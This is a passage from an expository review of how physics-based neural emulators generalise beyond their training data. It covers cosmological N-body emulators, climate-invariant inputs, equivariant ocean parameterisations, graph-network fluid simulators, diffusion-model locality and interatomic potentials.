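A later emulator with a finer grid gives a way to check this prediction. In *Field Level Neural Network Emulator for Cosmological N-body Simulations*, Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) followed 512 × 512 × 512 particles, spaced about half as far apart as D³M's, and used full simulations as the ground truth. The input was again the Zel'dovich displacement, and the network's output was added to it as a correction.

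The two networks compared here share the same basic architecture. The "styled" network takes the matter density as an extra input, which rescales the weights at every layer. It trained on 1,757 simulated universes, each with its own values of five cosmological parameters. The "fiducial" network has no such input and trained on universes that all shared one set of parameters, as D³M did. The styled network needs only the matter density because the choice of units accounts for the expansion rate, and the other three parameters affect only the starting conditions, which the Zel'dovich input already reflects.

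The fiducial network's errors depended much more on the cosmology than the styled network's did. The styled network was also somewhat better inside halos, the dense clumps in which galaxies form, even in a test universe whose parameters were close to the fiducial network's training values. Jamieson and colleagues take this as a sign that even small changes in matter density have an effect in the most strongly clustered regions. This agrees with the theory and means that the rule D³M learned is nearly, but not exactly, universal.

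However, the styled network had two advantages in this comparison, since it received the matter density and trained on far more varied universes. A network trained on the varied universes without the matter density would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

One of the fiducial network's errors suggests that variety in the training data mattered in its own right. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the distribution of matter, and the ripple's shape depends on the ratio of ordinary matter to all matter. The fiducial network was trained on only one such ratio, and it distorted the ripple in universes with other ratios. The error appeared on very large scales, where straight-line motion is nearly correct and the input already contains the right ripple, so passing the input through almost unchanged would have been better. The network had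 probably adapted to the one pattern in its training data. The small change in the law of motion is an unlikely cause on these scales.

The styled network did less well in universes with little matter but strong clustering. Particles there travel unusually far, and their motion depends on matter over a wider region than the network can process around each particle. A version with three layers of resolution did even worse, and in the worst cases it did worse than a standard fast solver. Adding a fourth layer helped. An input that carries the new condition correctly can therefore still be of limited use if the network processes too little of it at once.

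*Field-level Emulation of Cosmic Structure Formation with Cosmology and Redshift Dependence* (Jamieson, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor that also receives the growth factor, so it can predict earlier times. Its errors still vary with the cosmology, and they grow with the strength of clustering, at late times as well as in extreme universes. Jamieson and colleagues attribute both patterns to the difficulty of the problem.

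The 2022 paper also includes a test in which the new condition enters only through the input. The emulator's training universes all began with fluctuations that followed a bell curve. Some theories of the early universe predict slight departures from that curve, known as primordial non-Gaussianity. Jamieson and colleagues ran the emulator, without retraining, on six simulations with such departures and one without. The error distributions were indistinguishable.

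The researchers call this unsurprising, because the physics of clustering stays the same and the network had already been trained on a huge range of densities. The test is also gentle, since the departures change the starting field by only a fraction of a percent. They checked the errors in particle positions and velocities, but left it to later work to test whether the emulator preserves the faint statistical traces astronomers would look for.

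### When the first estimate is wrong

If a good input accounts for most of the success, a bad input should spoil it. MG-NECOLA, a 2026 emulator, happens to test this. It predicts structure in universes with f(R) gravity, a modified law of gravity in which an extra force strengthens gravity by up to a third but fades in dense regions.

*MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate input than the Zel'dovich approximation. A fast solver, MG-PICOLA, first runs a rough version of the whole simulation with the modified force included, and the network then corrects the particles' positions. The solver takes about 1,000 seconds of processor time and the network another 180 seconds, compared with about 1.8 million seconds for the full simulation. The data were 100 pairs of rough and full simulations, 70 of them for training. The pairs covered four strengths of the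 additional force, but the other cosmological parameters were fixed and neutrinos had no mass.

Real neutrinos have a small mass. They move too fast to settle into small structures, so the more mass they have, the less matter clumps on small scales. The modified force has the opposite effect, so a network that had only learned to add clumping would get this wrong. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues tested MG-NECOLA with ordinary gravity and three neutrino masses, and measured the error in the strength of clustering down to scales of about 30 million light-years. The error was below 1% for a total mass of 0.1 electronvolts (here a unit of mass), below 2% for 0.2 and below 4% for 0.4. With ordinary gravity and massless neutrinos, the solver alone was about 5% too low at the small end of this range, and the network reduced the error to less than 0.5%.

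These results are good, but the solver can model massive neutrinos approximately, so the network's input already showed the reduced clumping they cause. The network only had to correct the solver's usual small-scale errors without undoing that reduction. This ability is useful but more modest than predicting the effect of a kind of matter that was absent from training.

In another test, on 98 universes with various parameters, the average clustering strength was close to the reference value. However, the matter density in this test ranged only from 0.25 to 0.35, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for D³M. The reference values also came from another emulator, whose own accuracy is only "better than 95%".

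The network failed when Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues combined modified gravity with massive neutrinos. In the two universes they examined, the solver's output was badly wrong, underestimating clustering even on moderately large scales. The network recovered much of the missing clustering but could not restore the correct result. They explain that it had learned to make local corrections to a roughly correct input, and these cases needed more than local corrections.

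An earlier workshop paper, also called *MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2025), described one of these cases more favourably. It tested a version trained at only one strength of the force on a universe with the same force strength and neutrino mass as one of the two later failures. The paper presented the result as evidence of robust generalisation, because the network cut the solver's average error from 25% to 9% and kept it below 5% on scales smaller than about 100 million light-years. But if the average over all scales was 9% and the error on small scales was below 5%, the error on larger scales, where a local correction can do least, must have been above 9%. Both descriptions are compatible with the result, since the network improved the solver's estimate considerably but still left it poor.

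### The same new physics in the opposite direction

Massive neutrinos cause a different kind of problem for networks that infer the universe's parameters from its structure. *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025) studies such networks, which are not simulators. They take 79 numbers describing how strongly matter clusters on different scales and estimate the cosmological parameters.

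The researchers first trained a network on 22,000 simulations of standard universes, with massless neutrinos. They then trained it further on a much smaller set in which neutrinos had mass, and compared it with a network trained only on the smaller set. They hoped the first stage would reduce the number of computationally intensive simulations needed. It did when measured by the total error over all parameters, in the best case by almost a factor of ten.

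However, the first stage could make the estimates of two parameters, the neutrino mass and the overall strength of clustering, less accurate than those of a network not trained on the standard universes. This effect, known as negative transfer, appeared when the input was the "marked" power spectrum, a version of the clustering data that is especially sensitive to neutrinos. It was clearest when few neutrino simulations were available. It did not show in the total error because the estimates of other parameters had improved.

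This happens because heavier neutrinos and a lower overall strength of clustering both reduce clustering on small scales. Only the second explanation was possible in the standard universes, so the network learned to attribute weak small-scale clustering to low overall strength, and had to unlearn that association before it could learn the new task. To check this explanation, Krishnaraj and colleagues measured how much each scale contributed to each estimate, before and after further training on 50 neutrino simulations. After the training, the network used the small scales to estimate neutrino mass. Their influence on the estimated clustering strength had changed sign, and that estimate relied more on large scales.

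This is a concept shift. Once neutrinos can have mass, the same 79 numbers call for a different estimate, and the input doesn't include which kind of universe they came from. The same new physics was easier for MG-NECOLA because its input already included the approximate effect of the neutrinos, and the correction it had to add stayed much the same.

Krishnaraj and colleagues found no such harm for modified gravity, using the ordinary clustering data, or for one type of primordial non-Gaussianity whose effects are easier to distinguish from those of the standard parameters. Of the network designs they tried, the best had a spare output that was unused in the first stage and estimated the new parameter in the second. The worst froze the first network and trained only a new final part on top of it. With more than about a hundred neutrino simulations, even this design's total error was higher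 than that of a network trained from scratch.

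## Variables and symmetries under which the law does not change

Nusser and Colberg found that the law of motion for cosmic matter becomes almost the same in every universe when time is measured by the growth of structure. The 2018 cosmology network benefited from this by luck. In other fields researchers look for such variables on purpose, because a good choice can bring a new case inside the range of the training data.

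### A pendulum on the Moon

The period $P$ of a pendulum that swings through a small angle depends on its length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$:

$$P = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

Suppose a network trains on Earth pendulums between 0.5 and 10 metres long and then has to predict the period of a 1-metre pendulum on the Moon. Gravity is 9.81 m/s² on Earth and 1.62 m/s² on the Moon. If the inputs are length $L$ and gravity $g$, every training example has the same $g$, so the data contain no evidence about the effect of gravity. A network whose output doesn't depend on $g$ would fit the data perfectly. It would predict 2.0 seconds for the Moon pendulum, but the correct answer is 4.9 seconds.

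If the network receives only the ratio $L/g$ as input, predicting the Moon pendulum's period requires interpolation in that ratio rather than extrapolation in gravity. The training pendulums cover values from 0.05 to 1.02 s², and the Moon pendulum has a value of 0.62 s². An Earth pendulum about 6.1 metres long has the same value and the same period.

The person who chose the input had to know that only the ratio matters, since the training data did not show it. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out that in this case the units are enough to work it out. Length is in metres, gravity in metres per second squared and mass in kilograms, and the only way to combine them into a number of seconds is $\sqrt{L/g}$ times a constant. So the mass can't matter, and the data are needed only to find the constant, for which one good measurement is enough.

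The general result, the Buckingham Pi theorem of 1914, is that any law that holds in every system of units can be written in terms of dimensionless quantities, which are combinations whose units cancel. The number of independent dimensionless quantities formed from the inputs is the number of inputs minus the number of independent units. For the pendulum, this is 3 − 3 = 0, so only a constant remains.

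If the pendulum swings widely, its starting angle matters too. An angle is already dimensionless, so the constant becomes an unknown function of the angle. A network trained on swings of up to 20° would still have to extrapolate to a swing of 90°, whether on Earth or on the Moon. Dimensionless inputs reduce the number of ways a case can differ from the training data, but the case can still fall outside the training range of the remaining variables.

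### One observation for a family of cases

A change of units is one example of a symmetry. A network $f$ is equivariant under a transformation $T$ if

$$f(Tx) = T f(x)$$

for every input $x$. Transforming the input and then predicting gives the same result as predicting first and then transforming the output. If $T$ turns a water tank by 90° about the vertical, the predicted accelerations turn by 90° as well. An equivariant network trained on a wave that moves east therefore needs no further examples to predict the same wave moving north.

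For the pendulum, $T$ can be a change in the unit of time. Suppose someone on the Moon measures time in ticks of 2.46 seconds. Gravity there is then 9.81 metres per tick squared, so a 1-metre pendulum on the Moon has the same input numbers as one on Earth. The period measured on Earth is 2.0 seconds, so the predicted period on the Moon is 2.0 ticks, or 4.9 seconds. With other units of time, the same measurement gives the period for every other strength of gravity.

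Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025) measured how much this can help in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*. Ocean models divide the sea into cells that are often too large to show eddies, so the team trained a network to predict how the missing eddies push on the larger currents. Its inputs are velocity gradients, the rates at which the current changes from place to place.

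The team encouraged symmetry under rotation and reflection through the data, by turning and mirroring each training snapshot to make eight. They built the symmetry under changes of units into the network itself. The output, a flux of momentum, has units of m²/s², and the gradients have units of 1/s, so a squared length has to come from somewhere. They used the width of a grid cell, $\Delta$:

$$\text{flux} = \Delta^2 \lVert X\rVert^2\, N\!\left(\frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}\right)$$

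Here $X$ is the list of gradients at nine neighbouring grid points, $\lVert X\rVert$ is its overall size, and $N$ is the trainable network. $N$ receives only the pattern of the gradients, as numbers that always lie between −1 and 1. The factors in front of $N$ restore the size.

This equivariant network and a plain one were both trained on a single grid, with cells 0.9° wide, at a depth of 5 metres. On held-out data from the same grid and depth, both had an $R^2$ of 0.81. On a finer grid of 0.4°, the equivariant network scored 0.87 and the plain one −2.71, which is far worse than always guessing the average. The plain network still put the eddies' effects in roughly the right places, with a pattern correlation of 0.85, but made them much too strong.

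The plain network regained its accuracy when Perezhogin and colleagues added the other grids and depths to its training data, so more data could replace the built-in symmetry here. The extra data for grid sizes are easy to get, because anyone with a detailed simulation can average it onto coarser grids. Inside a full global ocean model, the equivariant network did about as well as an existing conventional scheme.

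### A warmer climate in familiar terms

Extra data are harder to get for the future climate. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, looked for input variables whose distributions stay nearly the same as the world warms. Their networks predict how clouds, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten a column of air inside a climate model. They replaced three of the usual inputs:

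- **Specific humidity**, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, became relative humidity. Warm air can hold about 7% more vapour per degree, so specific humidity goes far out of range in a warmer climate. Relative humidity divides by that maximum and stays mostly between 0 and 1.
- **Temperature** became the buoyancy of a plume of air rising from near the surface, which is closely related to whether storms form.
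- **Latent heat flux**, the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, was divided by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation. What remains depends mainly on the wind.

These variables need not be dimensionless. Plume buoyancy has units of acceleration. The aim is a stable distribution, which cancelling the units doesn't guarantee.

The hardest test used a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The networks trained on a climate 4 °C colder than the reference and then made predictions for one 4 °C warmer. The table gives their mean squared errors in W²/m⁴, alongside those of networks trained in the warm climate.

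| Model | Trained cold, tested cold | Trained cold, tested warm | Trained warm, tested warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, usual inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 362 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 355 |
| Linear regression, usual inputs | 288 | 759 | 643 |

Rescaling the inputs reduced the error in the warm climate by about 80%. The last column can be used to correct for difficulty, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did between seasons. The warm climate is about twice as hard as the cold one, even for a network trained in it. Compared with that network, the cold-trained network had 6 times the error with the usual inputs and only 1.2 times the error with the rescaled ones. Most of the rise in error from 169 to 422 with rescaled inputs is therefore due to the warm climate being harder.

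Linear regression also lost little accuracy by this measure, though it was less accurate to begin with. The flexibility that let the network fit the cold climate well seems to have made it less accurate in the warm one. As the network trained longer on the cold climate, its error in the warm one grew with the usual inputs but mostly fell with the rescaled inputs.

Beucler and colleagues also trained networks on both climates at once. The rescaled inputs still gave lower errors in about 95% of comparisons, especially consistently when there was plenty of data. This differs from the ocean result and is relevant to Köhler's open question about whether built-in physics still helps when the data are varied, but it doesn't answer that question for very large networks.

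### Inside a running climate model

All these errors are for single predictions on stored data. In a running climate model, where errors carry over into later inputs, the benefit has been smaller and less consistent.

In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 2,970 networks inside a climate model, in the climate they were trained on. Of the networks in the standard design, which used relative humidity, 42.7% ran for a simulated year without crashing. Using specific humidity instead lowered this share by 26 percentage points, but made no detectable difference to the temperature error of the runs that survived. The network with the smallest temperature biases used specific humidity, so testing only a few networks could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

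In a climate 4 °C warmer than the training one, far fewer networks lasted the year. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, found that 4.5% did so with specific humidity as an input and 13% with relative humidity. Adding wind, ozone and the angle of the sun raised this to 23%. They concluded that such choices help but can't replace training on several climates. However, they rescaled only humidity, not the other two variables.

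A later test, in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025), had no crashes. It used a neural network to replace only the part of a climate model that handles deep convection (tall storm clouds), and ran for five years with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. The error in rainfall was 0.98 mm per day with the usual humidity input and 0.85 with relative humidity. The network with the usual input had an error of 0.65 in the present climate, so relative humidity removed about 40% of the error added by warming. It also reduced the error in heat radiated to space, but increased the errors in sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, possibly because the model produced too much liquid cloud.

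The same researchers then trained a network on the warm climate and ran it in the present one. It did better than the network trained on the present climate had done in the warm one. A warmer world still has cold air far from the equator, so its data include many columns like today's, but today's data include few columns like those in the warmer tropics.

Relative humidity is now a common input. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which describes a $50,000 public competition to build such networks, lists it among the inputs.

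### Finding the right variables

Someone has to know the right variables beforehand, and a person who knows them already understands much of the law. Villar and colleagues assume that the list of inputs is complete and that all the units are known. Units can sometimes show that an input is missing. For example, no combination of a pendulum's length and mass gives seconds, so its period must depend on something else. But units don't reveal the missing inputs for a pendulum that swings under water. Buoyancy and drag lengthen its period, so $\sqrt{L/g}$ gives the wrong answer even though it still has units of seconds.

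To test candidate variables, Beucler and colleagues ranked them by how well a simple model carried over from the cold climate to the reference one, and kept the warmest climate for the final check. The order of testing mattered because the temperature variable seemed to do harm when they tried it alone, and proved useful only once they had also rescaled humidity.

A network can also learn the variables. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (2022) describes a first layer that takes the logarithms of the inputs, sums them with trainable weights and takes the exponential of the sum. The result is a product of powers of the inputs, such as $L^{a}g^{b}$, with the weights as exponents. A penalty during training favours products whose units cancel.

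*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) lets a network find its own climate-invariant variables. One part of the network compresses the temperature and humidity at each height into three numbers, and another part is trained to reconstruct them from those numbers. A penalty pushes two of the numbers to have the same distributions in the present climate as in one 4 °C warmer, while the third holds whatever can't be made to match. A predictor is then trained on the two matched numbers, using correct answers from the present climate only.

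In the warmer climate, the average $R^2$ was 0.26 with the usual inputs, 0.46 with two hand-made variables (relative humidity and plume buoyancy), and 0.53 with the learned variables. The learned variables did no better than the hand-made ones in a second version of the task, which included heating by radiation. The hand-made variables also gave more consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training from different random starts. They have not yet tried the method in a running climate model.

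Matching distributions is not enough. A variable that always equals 5 has the same distribution in every climate but is useless for prediction. Liu and O'Gorman had to limit the matching penalty because the learned variables collapsed towards constants when it was too strong. Even an informative variable with a stable distribution may have a different relation to rainfall in another climate. This concept shift can't be detected from the inputs alone.

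All of these methods use some information from outside the training conditions. Beucler and colleagues used a warmer simulation to rank their variables, Liu and O'Gorman used unlabelled inputs from the warm climate, and the product-of-powers layer uses known units. For the pendulum, no method could learn the effect of gravity from Earth measurements alone.

### When the symmetry is wrong

*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) warns that physical constraints, including symmetries, don't ensure generalisation and can reduce accuracy or stability. For example, when Beucler and colleagues trained on a cold planet with continents and tested on the ocean-covered one, rescaling the inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. One possible cause is the evaporation variable, which they note works less well over land, though this test didn't isolate it. Combining the rescaled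 inputs with standard methods against overfitting reduced the error to 229.

An exact symmetry can do more damage, because no amount of training can undo it. Suppose that someone builds a water simulator that is equivariant under every rotation in three dimensions, and doesn't give it the direction of gravity. Take a single drop at rest in mid-air, far from the walls and from other water. Rotating this input $x$ by any rotation $R$ leaves it unchanged, so equivariance requires

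$$f(x) = f(Rx) = R f(x)$$

for every $R$. The only acceleration that no rotation changes is zero. The simulator must therefore predict that the drop hovers, even if every drop in the training data falls.

Adding rotated copies to an ordinary network's training data leads to the same error. The copies would show identical drops falling in all directions, so the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is their average, which is again zero.

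The tank is symmetric only under rotations about the vertical, and a simulator built with only that symmetry avoids this problem. Another solution is to make gravity an input, as a vector that rotates with the water. Full rotational symmetry then holds, because rotating the water and gravity together does not change the physics.

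## Unseen wholes made of seen parts

Symmetry lets an equivariant network predict a rotated copy of a familiar wave, but most new cases aren't copies of old ones. Many, like the deep, hard-shaken tank, combine familiar parts in new ways. Predicting such cases accurately is called compositional generalisation. It is possible only if the parts combine fairly simply, for example if their effects add up or extend only a short distance.

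### When effects add up

Suppose a simulation of a shaken tank has three settings (the depth of the water, the strength of the shaking and the width of the tank) and each can take ten values. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Suppose also that each setting adds its own amount to the height $h$ of the highest wave, whatever the other two are:

$$h = h_0 + a_i + b_j + c_k$$

Here $h_0$ is the height in a baseline run with every setting at its first value, and $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ are the changes in height from moving one setting to its $i$-th, $j$-th or $k$-th value. With the baseline height and nine changes for each setting, there are 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 unknowns. The baseline run and 27 runs that each change one setting are enough to find them all. If the baseline height is 10 cm, and moving the three settings to their tenth values adds 4, 6 and 3 cm, the highest wave with all three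 at their tenth values is 23 cm, so there is no need to simulate that combination.

Suppose shaking has more effect in deeper water, which adds an interaction term of $0.1\,(i-1)(j-1)$ cm. In each of the 28 runs, $i$ or $j$ is 1, so the term is zero and the data are the same as before. When $i$ and $j$ are both 10, the term is 8.1 cm and the true height is 31.1 cm, so the additive prediction is 26% too low. If only the coefficient 0.1 is unknown, one more run is enough to determine it. If every pair of settings can interact in any way, predicting every height takes 271 runs, and if all three can interact together, it takes the full 1,000.

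Even when the effects add up, a flexible network trained on the 28 runs might not predict 23 cm unless it has an inductive bias towards sums.

### When effects are local

A rule is local if its output at each place depends only on the input near that place. For example, in a row of 100 black or white cells, each cell's next colour might depend only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are about 10³⁰ possible rows, but only eight patterns of three adjacent cells. If the same rule applies everywhere along the row, examples that contain all eight patterns determine what happens to every possible row, including rows much longer than any in the training data.

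This relies on equivariance as well as locality. If the rule could differ from position to position, the examples would have to show all eight patterns at every position, and a longer row would have positions with no data.

Local rules can still have distant effects over a rollout. In this example, influence can spread one cell per step, so after 50 steps a cell's colour can depend on cells 50 places away.

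Conventional simulators already work this way. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) points out that particle-based programs apply similar interaction rules to every body, "which is how they can simulate limitless scenarios". The paper proposes building the same assumption into a learned simulator.

### From a small tank to a long course of ramps

The 2020 graph network for water, sand and goop is a well-known example. At every time step, the simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues does the following:

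1. It links each particle to all others within a fixed radius. In most of the two-dimensional scenes this radius is 0.015 times the width of the container, which gives each particle roughly 10 to 20 neighbours.
2. It labels each link with the displacement and distance between the two particles.
3. It runs ten rounds of "message passing". In each round, one small network computes a list of numbers for every link, and another uses the lists from a particle's links to update that particle's own numbers.
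4. A last small network turns each particle's numbers into an acceleration.

In one time step, influence can therefore travel at most 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 container widths.

For the main test, the team trained the network on a block of water falling onto one to five ramps, with up to about 2,500 particles and 600 time steps. They then ran it on a container with 32 times the area, where several streams of water poured over a complicated course of slides and ramps. By the end there were 85,000 particles, 34 times as many as in training, and the simulation ran for 5,000 steps, about eight times as long. It stayed stable and the water moved realistically.

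However, the team judged these larger scenes by eye and published no error figures for them. On ordinary held-out runs with ramps, the typical error along each axis was about 0.00007 container widths after one step, but averaged 0.11 widths over a full rollout. Some of this growth is unavoidable because splashing water is chaotic, so tiny differences soon send individual particles to different places. When the researchers compared where the material was overall, rather than where each particle was, the errors for water and sand tended to fall towards the end as the material settled. The large scenes are good evidence that the local rule still produces realistic motion at a new scale, but weaker evidence that the water ends up in the right places.

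The same team also trained one network on scenes that mixed water, sand and goop. Three materials have six kinds of contact, three of them between different materials. Separate runs of each material would contain no information about these mixed contacts, just as the 28 tank runs contained none about the interaction term, so the training scenes had to include the materials together.

### Adding a route for distant effects

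*WorldParticle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a particle simulator with both local and global parts. In each time step, simple arithmetic first moves the particles under known outside forces such as gravity, and a network then corrects their positions and velocities for the effects they have on each other. The network first summarises each particle's neighbourhood. It then uses attention, an operation that lets the numbers for each particle depend on those of every other particle, and repeatedly merges similar summaries to save computing time.

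Wang and colleagues removed the parts of their water model one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the local part, the network lost fine detail and its errors built up, while removing the global part left it unable to carry pressure across the fluid. Water hardly compresses, so a push at one end of a tank raises the pressure at the other end almost at once. A rule that uses only a small neighbourhood can't reproduce this in one step.

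In one test, the network predicted a plausible collapse for a pile of sand shaped like a tiger, although its training piles had simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the familiar local neighbourhoods, which is reasonable because a grain inside a tiger's leg has much the same surroundings as one inside a cylinder. But this network also combines information from the whole pile, so the test doesn't show that locality alone was responsible.

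Their tests of size and duration were much milder than those of 2020. The fluid model was trained on about 7,000 particles and tested on 9,000, and a cloth model was trained on sequences of 200 frames and tested on 250. Attention between all the particles takes so much memory that the network can handle only about 50,000 of them on one large graphics processor.

WebWire's November 2026 press release, *A single AI model simulates the behavior of many substances*, makes the system sound more general than it is. Wang and colleagues used one network design for all six kinds of system in the paper, but trained a separate network for each. Most of the "unseen materials" have new values of properties such as viscosity and stiffness, from the same ranges as in training. One use suggested in the press release, simulating oil sloshing against an elastic valve, would require data on how fluids and elastic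 solids interact. A single network for both is still future work.

### New images from old patches

Researchers have worked out the consequences of locality most fully for image generators. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) studied networks that learn to remove noise from images. Such a network generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

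It is surprising that this produces anything new. Let $y$ be the current noisy image and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the training images. The denoiser with the lowest possible training error moves $y$ towards a weighted average of the training images, with weights

$$w_n \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_n\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

where $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. As $\alpha_t$ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks and nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. The result is an exact copy of that image. A network that learned its task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training data.

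Convolutional networks can't learn this ideal rule, because they are local and roughly equivariant under shifts. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best rule that such a network can follow. If the network is local, it weights the training images separately for each pixel, based only on the small patch around that pixel, so different parts of the picture can come from different training images. If it is also equivariant, a patch from one place in a training image can appear anywhere in the new one. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

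Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two. A local denoiser with 3 × 3 pixel patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

To test how well the theory predicts individual pictures, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. The formula needs no training, but they first had to measure how the patch size shrinks as the noise is removed. The pictures matched closely. The abstract gives a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images, though the detailed results for one of them, CIFAR10, are closer to 0.90.

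The theory agreed less well with a network that also has attention, which isn't local. Its median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only copies. This network often produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted an incoherent mosaic. On photographs of faces, a version of the theory without equivariance was a better match for one of the convolutional networks, possibly because eyes and mouths occur in nearly the same place in every photograph.

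Locality also explains some familiar mistakes. The networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted these too. In the last stages of generation, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so the rule for one leg doesn't depend on how many other legs there are, and the garment can be wrong even when every patch looks right. The number of legs is a global constraint, like the total amount of water in a tank, and a local rule satisfies such a constraint only if local conditions are enough to enforce it.

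A simulator also has to meet a stricter standard than an image generator. Many different mosaics can be acceptable pictures, but a given starting state of a tank has one correct outcome. Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains how a network can produce new combinations, but the theory doesn't show that the network will produce the correct one.

### From crystals to liquids

Interatomic potentials, which compute the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, are a hard test of this idea because researchers can check them against quantum-mechanical calculations. Most of these networks are local by design. As Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, set out, the total energy is a sum of one contribution per atom:

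$$E = \sum_i E_i(\text{neighbourhood of atom } i), \qquad \mathbf{f}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

The network learns a function $E_i$ that gives each atom's contribution to the total energy. This contribution can depend in a complicated way on all the atoms nearby. The total energy is the sum of the contributions, and the sum can have any number of terms, so the same network works for ten atoms or ten thousand. The force $\mathbf{f}_i$ on an atom is the rate at which the total energy falls as the atom's position $\mathbf{r}_i$ changes.

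MACE-MP-0, an early general-purpose potential, was trained on about 1.58 million snapshots of some 146,000 inorganic materials, almost all of them crystals near their lowest-energy arrangement. Yet in *A foundation model for atomistic materials chemistry*, Batatia, Benner and colleagues (2025) used it to run stable simulations of liquid water, burning hydrogen, a battery cell and even a small protein. They describe its out-of-distribution performance as "remarkable". It probably works on these systems because many of the local surroundings in them resemble surroundings somewhere in the training crystals, which together contain 89 elements.

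*A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025) points out that a stable simulation isn't necessarily accurate. Batatia and colleagues themselves claim only "qualitative and at times quantitative accuracy". Familiar parts don't guarantee accuracy either, as Nourollah and colleagues found with their new molecules.

### Forces that are too weak

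Deng and colleagues found a consistent error, which they call systematic softening, in MACE-MP-0 and two other potentials, M3GNet and CHGNet. The training snapshots come mostly from calculations that move atoms step by step towards a nearby low-energy arrangement, so nearly all the data lie close to such arrangements. Farther away, the energy predicted by the networks rises too gradually, so they underestimate both energies and forces.

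To measure the softening, they took 1,000 compounds from outside the training data and heated each to 1,000 kelvin in a simulation to shake the atoms out of their usual positions. They then plotted the predicted forces against the quantum-mechanical ones and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means no softening. For each of the three networks, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds.

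Most predictions for surfaces and for crystals with missing or misplaced atoms had the same error. An atom at a surface lacks neighbours on one side, so its surroundings may have no close match in the training data. Locality can't help here because the parts are new as well as the whole.

Softening can cause large errors in predictions of how fast ions move through a battery. An ion moves through a crystal by jumping from one site to the next, and it has to cross an energy barrier to do so. Across about 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error in the barrier was 0.30 eV with MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV with CHGNet and 0.49 eV with M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. The rate of jumps depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature an error of 0.30 eV changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 100,000.

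Because much of the error is in the same direction, a small amount of data can reduce it. Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's forces for one lithium compound by a single number, which they fitted to one high-energy arrangement. This correction removed most of the softening, raising the slope from 0.86 to 0.97, but it reduced the average force error by only about 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre). Adjusting all the network's weights with ten arrangements reduced the average force error to 0.125 eV per ångström.

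### Better data in 2025 and 2026

Newer training sets include atomic arrangements far from energy minima. The largest public one, OMat24, has more than 100 million structures, many with atoms displaced at random or heated to as much as 3,000 kelvin. In *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025) tested the effect of training on OMat24 by having 19 networks predict the cleavage energy of 36,718 surfaces of metallic compounds. Cleavage energy is the energy needed, per unit area of new surface, to split a crystal along a given plane.

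| Network design | Training data | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN | Near-equilibrium crystals | 14.7% |
| eSEN | OMat24 | 2.9% |
| MACE | Near-equilibrium crystals | 24.6% |
| MACE | OMat24 | 6.1% |
| EquiformerV2 | OMat24 | 3.7% |
| EquiformerV2 | Surfaces with attached molecules | 62.7% |

Mehdizadeh and Schindler conclude that the choice of data matters more than the design of the network. They credit the unusual arrangements in OMat24. This is plausible, but OMat24 also has over 60 times as many structures as the near-equilibrium set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the arrangements from the effect of size.

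The last row of the table shows that a lot of training data isn't enough by itself. The network in that row trained on a huge collection of surfaces, but its predictions of cleavage energy were far worse than always guessing the average. Cleavage energy is the difference between the energy of a slab with two exposed surfaces and the energy of the same material inside a crystal. Mehdizadeh and Schindler suspect that the network got the energy inside the crystal wrong because its training data contained no solid crystals.

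Some underestimates remain. Three of the most accurate networks were wrong by more than 100% in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Most of these errors were underestimates, probably for surfaces with unusual atomic surroundings.

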